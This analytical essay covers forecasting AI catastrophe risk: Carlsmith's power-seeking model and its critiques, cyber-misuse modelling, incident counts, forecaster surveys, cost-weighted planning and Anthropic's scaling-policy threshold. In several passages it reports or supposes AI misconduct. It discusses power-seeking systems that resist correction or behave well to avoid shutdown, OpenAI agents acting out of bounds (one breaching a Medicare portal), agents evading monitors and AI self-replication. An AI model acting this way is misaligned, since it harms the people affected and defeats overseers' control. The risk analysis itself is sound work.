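Even an exact forecast of when AI will be able to run a serious cyberattack on its own would not be enough to estimate how likely a disaster is. Harm also depends on whether someone with bad intentions gets access to the AI or the AI itself misbehaves, whether safeguards and defences fail, and how quickly people respond. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to ask whether a new capability changes an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

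The date a dangerous capability arrives determines when the risk begins, but the size of the risk depends mostly on other factors, such as the yearly chance of disaster after that. Suppose the capability arrives in 2028 and then brings a constant 0.5% chance of disaster each year. The chance of a disaster by 2040 is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%. If the capability arrives in 2033 instead, the chance is about 3%. With a yearly chance of 5%, the figures are about 46% for arrival in 2028 and 30% for arrival in 2033. In this example, a tenfold disagreement about the yearly chance changes the result far more than a five-year disagreement about the date.

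### Carlsmith's six premises

A mechanistic estimate of harm breaks the path to a disaster into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a prominent example written at Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI will cause an *existential catastrophe* (an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. The paper considers AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Power is useful for almost any goal, so such a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek it and to resist correction.

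Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows how superforecasters answered when Good Judgment asked them about the same premises in 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
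| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of 40% because developers will test for dangerous behaviour and have reasons not to deploy systems they distrust. He also gave the fifth premise 40%, because $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might still regain control after damage on that scale. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

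All these numbers are judgments, and Carlsmith called them unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind.

The superforecasters thought the dangerous capability was more likely than Carlsmith did, but they put the overall risk at only 1%. They disagreed with him mainly about what would happen after deployment. In Carlsmith's model, the arrival of the capability directly affects only the first premise. If that premise were certain and nothing else changed, his estimate of the overall risk would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. But an early arrival would also leave less time to learn how to build safe systems, which should raise the probability of the third premise. A forecaster who changes the expected arrival date therefore has to reconsider the other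 premises too.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low, partly because of how Carlsmith had calculated it. Soares pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step somewhere near 50%, so a chain of n steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, with Carlsmith's estimate in between. This error is known as the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Soares's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump roughly a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him about even odds at each.

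Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people tend to forget how much those steps should change their estimates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control and a 50% chance that it is easy. If it is hard, each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance, and treating the steps as independent gives 0.5⁴, or 6%. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or 33%, because once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control. The second step then has an 82% chance, and the later ones almost 90%.

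A chain of conditions also leaves out catastrophes that happen by other routes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. Five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, would give a total chance of 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Soares added that survival can be written as a chain. If survival required at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), an easy technical problem (75%) and a careful research culture (60%), its probability would be 22.5%.

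Carlsmith had anticipated much of this criticism by calling the estimate a lower bound and suggesting that other forms of power-seeking might add a percentage point or two. Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims require many things to go wrong, and that hiding the steps doesn't make such claims more likely. If a common cause links several steps, the forecaster should make it a separate premise. Almost any story of this kind of catastrophe includes powerful AI, great damage and a loss of human control, so Carlsmith doubted that the chain left out most of the risk. Humanity might also survive even if not all three conditions in the survival chain are met.

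Carlsmith also gave a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence against the objection, because Carlsmith knew the longer version's answer and had tried to keep the two consistent. The superforecasters' estimates support Soares better. The product of their six medians is 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole. A product of medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products, but Soares's argument implies a gap in this direction. Soares's own estimate also fell, from 77% with three steps to 69% with six.

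The number of steps can't explain most of the disagreement, however, because Soares and Carlsmith still gave very different estimates when they used the same steps. They disagreed partly about how societies respond to a major accident. Soares expected them to learn little, and cited the failure to ban risky virus research after COVID-19. Carlsmith cited the retreat from nuclear power after much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Soares also thought that few AI systems would be capable of causing a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, so there might be no warning. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this and considered raising the probability of the fifth premise. Doubling it to 80% would double the overall estimate.

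### Modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks

Misuse is easier to model than a loss of control, because criminals already commit many of the crimes that AI might make easier. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss:

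loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the chance that the attacker completes every stage, such as getting into the network and then running malicious software. Because the four factors are multiplied together, the expected loss would be about five times as large if AI raised each factor by half. Errors also multiply, so if the estimate of each factor is twice its true value, the estimated loss will be 16 times the true value.

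Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses without AI, then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain test problems. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The model's inputs differ greatly in quality:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
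| AI's test scores | Measurement |
| Attacks and losses without AI | Incomplete records and case studies, adjusted by experts |
| What a test score implies for real attacks | Judgment |
| Attackers' access to the AI | Assumed to be unrestricted |
| Improvements in defence | Left out |

The third input links capability to harm, and no data existed for it. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to make estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Each gave 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. One expert's estimate for one factor was a third of that factor's value without AI. Another gave the same estimate however hard the test problem was.

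Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts' estimate.

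With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because it gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, which lowered the averages. The second reason is a flaw in the method and doesn't reflect a change in the risk itself. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

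Some of the model's omissions bias its loss estimates in a known direction. Including safeguards that keep attackers away from the AI would lower the estimated losses, and the model could do this with one more factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Murray and colleagues left it out because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading models. Including better defences would also lower the estimate. New kinds of attack would raise it, but the method cannot estimate a type of attack that has never happened. The model also has little room left to represent more capable AI. Its highest setting is an AI that solves the hardest problems in both tests, and AI had already reached 82% on Cybench by the end of 2025.

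The model is still more useful than a single number for "cyber risk" because critics can dispute each link separately. Researchers could replace some of the judgments by measuring how much AI helps people attack test networks, but they could not run a realistic trial of state espionage or measure the effect of an AI that does not yet exist.

### Counting AI incidents

The statistical alternative is to count harmful incidents and extend the trend. Its great advantage is that real incidents already reflect attackers' motives, the strength of safeguards and the speed of the response, along with any factors a modeller would forget. This may be the best method available for frequent, reliably recorded harms such as card fraud.

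Reports of AI incidents are much less reliable. The number of reported incidents is a product:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose that 200 AI incidents happen each year and companies detect half of them. If they disclose a tenth of those they detect, the public count is 10. If they disclose 40% the next year, the count rises to 40, even though AI has become no more dangerous. Better monitoring would also raise the count. Use of AI also grows, so an analyst would need to divide the count by the number of tasks that AI agents perform, a figure companies seldom publish.

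OpenAI's disclosures show how large this problem can be. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A public count made in August would have missed it. A count made in October would show a cluster in May and June, but outsiders could not tell whether the agents had behaved worse in those months or OpenAI's staff had looked harder. OpenAI would also look more dangerous than a competitor with as many incidents that published none.

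Crime records have similar gaps. Murray and colleagues note that attackers mostly publicise their successes, while victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations and can only report the ones they notice. Values for the same statistic vary widely between sources.

We could learn little about rare catastrophes even from a complete record. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI has not killed millions of people in that time. The probability of four years without such an event would be 99.6% if its yearly chance were 0.1%, and 96.1% if its yearly chance were 1%. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only 51% to 49%. At the usual 5% significance level, four years without such an event rule out only yearly chances above 53%. These calculations also assume a constant risk, but AI in 2026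 can do far more than it could in 2022.

Averages can also mislead when a few huge events cause much of the harm. In a common model of such losses, the chance that an incident is more than x times the smallest size is x^(−α). If α is 1.2, only one incident in 4,000 is more than 1,000 times the smallest, but these incidents account for a quarter of expected harm. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 78% chance of containing none of them, and its average would then be too low. Murray and colleagues think that cyberattack damage probably follows a pattern like this, and that asking experts for an average may miss the largest losses.

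A catastrophe might also not be a larger version of a past incident. Carlsmith points out that a system with harmful long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, because seizing power too early would get it shut down. If so, years without incidents would be weak evidence of safety. Incident reports are more useful as evidence about particular steps in a chain of events leading to harm. If an agent gets past its monitoring but does no damage, the incident adds almost nothing to total losses, but it shows that the safeguard can fail. Many such incidents could show how often it fails.

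### What forecasters think the risk is

The remaining method is to ask people for the probability. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants estimated the chance of human extinction and of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the figures for all causes combined.

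| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts' probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Experts who choose to study a danger probably start out more worried about it than most people. Superforecasters built their record on near-term questions, and accuracy on those questions has not shown which group to believe about extinction. Participants may also have debated less than the study's design suggests, since at least one later recalled hardly any arguing in their group.

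In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 were concerned participants, all domain experts. They read the other side's arguments and discussed them with a moderator. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, but neither group moved much towards the other. The sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the concerned participants ended with 20%.

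The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed about capability. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 at about 90%. Some sceptics thought that such an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups' forecasts of harm were much closer when the period was extended to the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly the harm would come.

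The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code, *adversarial-collab*, include each participant's probability of catastrophe conditional on each answer to a crux. For example, a sceptic might give such a finding a 10% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it occurs and 0.02% if it doesn't. The sceptic's present estimate should then be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.02%, or about 0.12%. The finding would raise that estimate about eightfold but still leave it at a twentieth of the other group's median.

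As groups, the participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. A better forecast of AI capability by 2030 would therefore have done little to settle their dispute about catastrophe.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests rating the strength of the evidence that a harm will occur separately from the strength of the evidence that it will not. If an analyst assigns 5% support to a catastrophe and 35% to its absence, the remaining 60% is uncommitted, and the probability could be from 5% to 65%. If another analyst assigns 5% and 90%, the range is only 5% to 10%. Both might give the same low number if asked for a single probability, but the first has much more reason to look for further evidence.

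## Which forecasting errors cost most in safety decisions

For an agency preparing for a dangerous AI capability, a forecast date that is five years too late usually does more harm than one that is five years too early. Average error counts both mistakes equally, so the forecast with the smallest average error can be the wrong one to plan by.

### A planning rule for unequal costs

Suppose an agency must choose a date, q, by which its safeguards will be ready. Each year of being early costs one unit, and each year of being late costs k units. F(q) is the probability that the capability arrives by q. If the agency moves q slightly later, its cost rises at a rate of k if the capability arrives before q, and falls at a rate of 1 if it arrives afterwards. The best date is the one at which the two effects balance:

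k × F(q) = 1 − F(q)

F(q) = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If being a year late is as bad as being a year early, an agency should plan for the median of its forecast. If being a year late is nine times as bad, it should plan for the 10th percentile.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder has a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The table applies the rule to that forecast, assuming probability is spread evenly between mid-2027 and mid-2032.

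| Cost of a year late ÷ cost of a year early | Percentile to plan for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10th | mid-2027 |
| 4 | 20th | autumn 2028 |
| 1 | 50th | mid-2032 |
| 1/9 | 90th | 2085 |

If k is 9, planning for the median instead of mid-2027 raises the agency's expected loss by ten units, the same loss as preparing ten years too early. An education ministry for which being early is nine times as bad as being late would be correct to plan for 2085 using the same forecast.

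By August 2026, the median of Lifland's forecast had moved two and a half years earlier, to January 2030, but the 10th percentile had moved only to June 2027, even assuming the fastest possible development. An agency with a k of 9 would hardly have changed its plan. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that even the later Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would probably arrive in 2027. An agency still preparing for mid-2032 would then have been about five years behind.

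The rule gives the date by which the safeguards must be ready, so work on them has to start earlier. If they take two years to build, the agency had to start in mid-2025 to be ready by mid-2027, before Lifland had published the forecast. Once the starting date has passed, a more precise forecast does little to help the agency.

Preparing late may also do the same harm however long the delay, for example if thieves copy an AI model and nobody can recover it. If that harm equals the burden of D years of early preparation, waiting makes sense for the agency only while the yearly chance of arrival is below 1 ÷ D. If D is 50, the limit is 2% a year. Lifland's December forecast implies about 9% a year from mid-2027, which is above that limit.

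### Six sources of error

A forecasting error does the most damage when it makes a risk seem further off than it is and nobody notices the error until it is too late to prepare. The table compares six sources of error on both counts.

| Source of error | Method most exposed | Usual direction | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Mechanistic models | Too late for AI so far | Within a year or two, if someone measures the input |
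| Missing mechanism | Extrapolation, and models that omit the mechanism | Too late if the mechanism speeds up progress, too early if it slows it | Once the effect is already large |
| Broken trend | Extrapolation | Too late after a speed-up, too early after a slowdown | After several new AI models, often a year or more |
| Worn-out measure | Extrapolation, and experts who rely on benchmarks | Usually too late, because scores near the maximum hide progress | In advance, as scores approach the maximum |
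| Too narrow a range | Expert judgment | Leaves out both early and late dates | After many forecasts have resolved |
| Mistakes that all methods share | Averages of several forecasts | Too late for AI so far | Last, because the forecasts still agree |

A wrong input does limited damage if someone keeps measuring it. The biological anchors model assumed much too little algorithmic progress, but later measurements exposed the error, and anyone could change the number. An input that rests on opinion is harder to check. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size, its questions and their framing.

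METR also found that the report's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before it could replace all the researchers. Six months later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Omitting a mechanism is more dangerous than getting a number wrong because nobody is measuring the missing quantity. It can also lead forecasters to predict developments too early, as when they extend a trend without allowing for shortages of chips or electricity.

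A broken trend can be hard to see on a chart. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) plots the combined revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic scale, where it looks almost straight. But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate when Todd wrote in 2026. One reason is that Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- to fourfold, so Anthropic's share kept rising. If a company with 90% of revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and its only competitor grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same. A forecaster who extended the total would predict too little revenue, and one who noticed the acceleration might look for a cause that does not exist.

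Saturated measures give more warning, but forecasters often keep using them because they have nothing better. Sarma and colleagues note that leading models all scored in the high 80s on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, so their scores barely differed. Leaked test questions have the opposite effect and make AI look more capable than it is. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, so it may have seen the test in training.

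A measure can also fail for only some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's suite, so it differs 40- to 60-fold between the two kinds of work. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, so an agency that used METR's suite to forecast when hacking will be automated might get a date that is much too late.

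If a range is too narrow and k is large, leaving out early dates does the most harm. In December, Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes by moving the median later and raising the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, which was reasonable after the errors in the previous model. But someone with a k of 9 also needs to allow for the possibility that the model's dates are too late.

Shared mistakes are the hardest to notice because comparing forecasts does not expose them. Climate scientists found this with related models. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. They add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same errors.

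### Matching errors to decisions

A research funder needs the whole probability distribution of AI arrival dates, because projects take different lengths of time. On Lifland's December forecast, an 18-month project had a 90% chance of finishing before the Automated Coder arrived, while a five-year project had about a 62% chance. If results are useless once it arrives, the longer project is worth choosing only if its results would be at least about one and a half times as valuable. The most damaging error here is a range that is too narrow, because a funder who is sure it will arrive in 2032 sees no risk in five-year projects, and one who is sure it will arrive in 2027 rejects them all.

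The main danger in setting capability thresholds is relying on a saturated metric, because a company's model can pass the dangerous level while its score barely changes. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety measures should take effect when a dangerous capability first exists, even if no customer can use it yet, and should be based on the shorter of the plausible timelines.

**Timing evaluations.** Evaluators are most vulnerable when a trend changes. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold between annual tests and 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. If the doubling time falls to two months, it grows 2.8-fold between quarterly tests. A company with a twofold safety margin could then pass the dangerous level between tests.

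**Writing law.** Legislators change laws slowly, so a law based on a forecast that missed a mechanism can do damage for years. For example, a law that applies only above a certain amount of training computation may miss models that get their ability from longer reasoning. Acting too early also does more harm in a legislature than in a testing agency, because a bad rule may stay in force long after the forecast behind it has changed. A legislature therefore has a lower k for detailed technical rules than for a power to inspect companies.

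Forecasting errors in either direction are harmful when the decision is whether to pause or slow AI development. If a pause comes too late, a dangerous system may already have been built or stolen. A mistaken pause delays useful technology and may give less careful companies the lead. People who agree on the forecast may still disagree about how to weigh these harms. An error shared by all the forecasting methods is especially harmful because a pause needs wide agreement.

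### Anthropic's threshold decision

At least one company's safety policy already relies partly on forecasts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. Its AI could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" double the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold over some period, and doubling the rate means about 81-fold growth in the same period.

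By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was close to this threshold. In its August risk report, the company estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement error, so anyone who insisted on an observed doubling would have let noise determine when the threshold counted as crossed.

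On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's report and the text of the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it stated in a stock-market filing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic's two statements are compatible because the first concerned a single model and the second concerned the company's expected progress.

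Basing such a decision on expected progress is sensible because benchmark scores reflect research from months before. If the scores lag by six months and progress is twice as fast as before, the company makes a year's worth of ordinary progress before it sees the change. On 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had failed in the past to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

The unequal-cost rule also applies to yes-or-no decisions like this one. Suppose that wrongly declaring the threshold met causes a loss of 1, and failing to declare a real crossing causes a loss of k. If the probability of a crossing is p, the company should declare the threshold met when k × p is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above 1 ÷ (1 + k). If k is 9, any probability above 10% is enough. The researchers could therefore have thought in July that the company had probably not crossed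 the threshold and still have had good reason to declare it met.

Outsiders cannot check an expected doubling. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic removed from its report. A company that wanted to avoid its threshold could just as easily forecast slower progress, and outsiders could not check that either.

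The decision also had milder consequences than it would have a year earlier. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, partly because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as one executive told TIME in a remark quoted by Semafor. Under the current policy, the company plans to log all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment and publish the findings. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone.

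Karnofsky (2026), who led the redesign at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, he felt enormous pressure to declare that AI systems lacked the relevant capabilities, because the alternative was a damaging pause with little public benefit. Milder consequences make it easier for a company to admit that it has crossed a threshold early. They also make the admission less useful, especially if the danger is great enough to justify a pause.

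### The case against acting on forecasts

The unequal-cost rule is only as good as its value of k, and people who fear AI can always choose a larger one. With k at 99, an agency should plan for the 1st percentile, which is in the part of the distribution that forecasters know least about. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. Large companies can comply with safety rules more easily than new competitors can, and limits on openly shared models may concentrate power in a few companies. Rules can also hamper people who use AI for defence. These drawbacks are easy to underrate because nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented.

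False alarms also make later warnings less effective. If officials act on 80% of warnings, and each false alarm makes them a quarter less likely to act on the next, they will act on only 34% of warnings after three false alarms. Karnofsky expects that if one company paused alone, most people would see it as crying wolf. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against people using its AI to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. One company may act on a 10% chance of danger, but governments and competitors may want much stronger evidence before they join in.

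An early rule may also require the wrong thing. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old security commitments, and his own emphasis on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), may have led the company to underinvest in less glamorous work against a wider range of attacks. If people think a safety measure is unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

Forecasts can also intensify competition between AI companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract talent as well as money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's first filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry when it reads a forecast that automated research will arrive in 2027.

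In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think experts disagree too deeply about the probability of catastrophe for policymakers to rely on such estimates. If policymakers restrict powerful AI to a few companies because of a forecast of catastrophe, they may create the concentrated power and single points of failure that make society fragile. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever causes it and whenever it happens. Better software patching, for example, helps against human hackers even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than feared.

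Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience is strongest for harms that resemble existing ones and that people can recover from. Sarma and colleagues accept part of it, citing the pair on the real-world barriers that can keep a capability from helping attackers. But they argue that resilience cannot replace forecasting. Governments need years to build retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so they must start before job losses appear, which requires judging how soon that might be. Sarma and colleagues also think better forecasting helps an adaptive strategy by showing what to watch and when to reconsider a policy.

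Slow adoption also offers little protection against AI that accelerates AI research, because the AI company is both the developer and the first user. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would be extremely dangerous. If they are right, society may have no chance to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that sudden change of this kind is unlikely, in which case plans for it could waste money or concentrate power.

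The harm from acting too early depends on the action. An agency that trains evaluators two years too soon still has useful staff, so it can plan for a date at the early end of the forecast. Banning a kind of AI two years too soon may do lasting damage, so a government should ask for more evidence before a ban unless the harm it fears is irreversible.

### Remedies, and where very fast progress defeats them

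**Reassessment triggers.** Officials can decide in advance which events will make them reconsider a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest doing so when AI can complete multiweek software projects alone, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. A trigger must also specify the kind of task, because AI's time horizon may be much longer on some tasks than on others. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and a horizon 20 times as long on easily checked tasks would be 240 hours, or six working weeks. Sarma and colleagues advise against treating triggers as automatic trip wires, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

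When progress is very fast, officials may have too little time between the trigger and the danger. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. A government that waited for the Automated Coder and then took three years to respond would probably be too late. It would need an earlier trigger and a response approved in advance, though Sarma and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify the right response so far ahead.

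Technical staff, the ability to test AI, systems for tracking its progress and channels for international coordination are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Such preparations are the best use of money when nobody knows the date. But Sarma and colleagues concede that many of them would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. A plan can also do fairly well in most scenarios and still be inadequate in the worst one. If time is very short, an agency may have to give up some long-term work for measures it can finish in months, such as tighter security at the leading companies.

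**Combined methods.** A median of several forecasts protects against one bad model, but it can hide an early warning. Suppose four of five equally credible forecasters are sure a capability will arrive after 2035, and the fifth is sure it will arrive before 2028. The median date is after 2035. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 20% chance of arrival before 2028, so an agency with a k of 9 should be ready by then. When progress is very fast, an average also moves too slowly because it mixes new forecasts with old ones.

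Modellers can publish sensitivity tests that show how far the forecast date moves when they change each input. Critics can use the results to decide which inputs to question, and researchers can use them to decide what to measure. Sarma and colleagues also want independent teams to reproduce influential models and look for cases where the models fail. Outside teams are important because modellers who vary only their own inputs will not find a mechanism they left out. Very fast progress can make even a well-tested model outdated before anyone finishes reviewing it. The AI Futures Project had to rethink its August forecasts in less than three months.

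Outside access to company data helps most with finding mechanisms that forecasts have left out, since the earliest signs of automated research appear inside companies. Reviewers differ greatly in how much they can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR had much deeper access for its later assessment of the pace of research, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. A company's access to a benchmark can also compromise a measure that outsiders rely on. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems, and the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

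A thorough review takes time. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and at twice its old pace the company would have made about five months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. Evaluators who worked inside companies all year would notice changes sooner, and as Mowshowitz understands it, Anthropic accepts this arrangement. The evaluators would still need the right to publish a warning, and a government or another outside body would need the power to act on it quickly.
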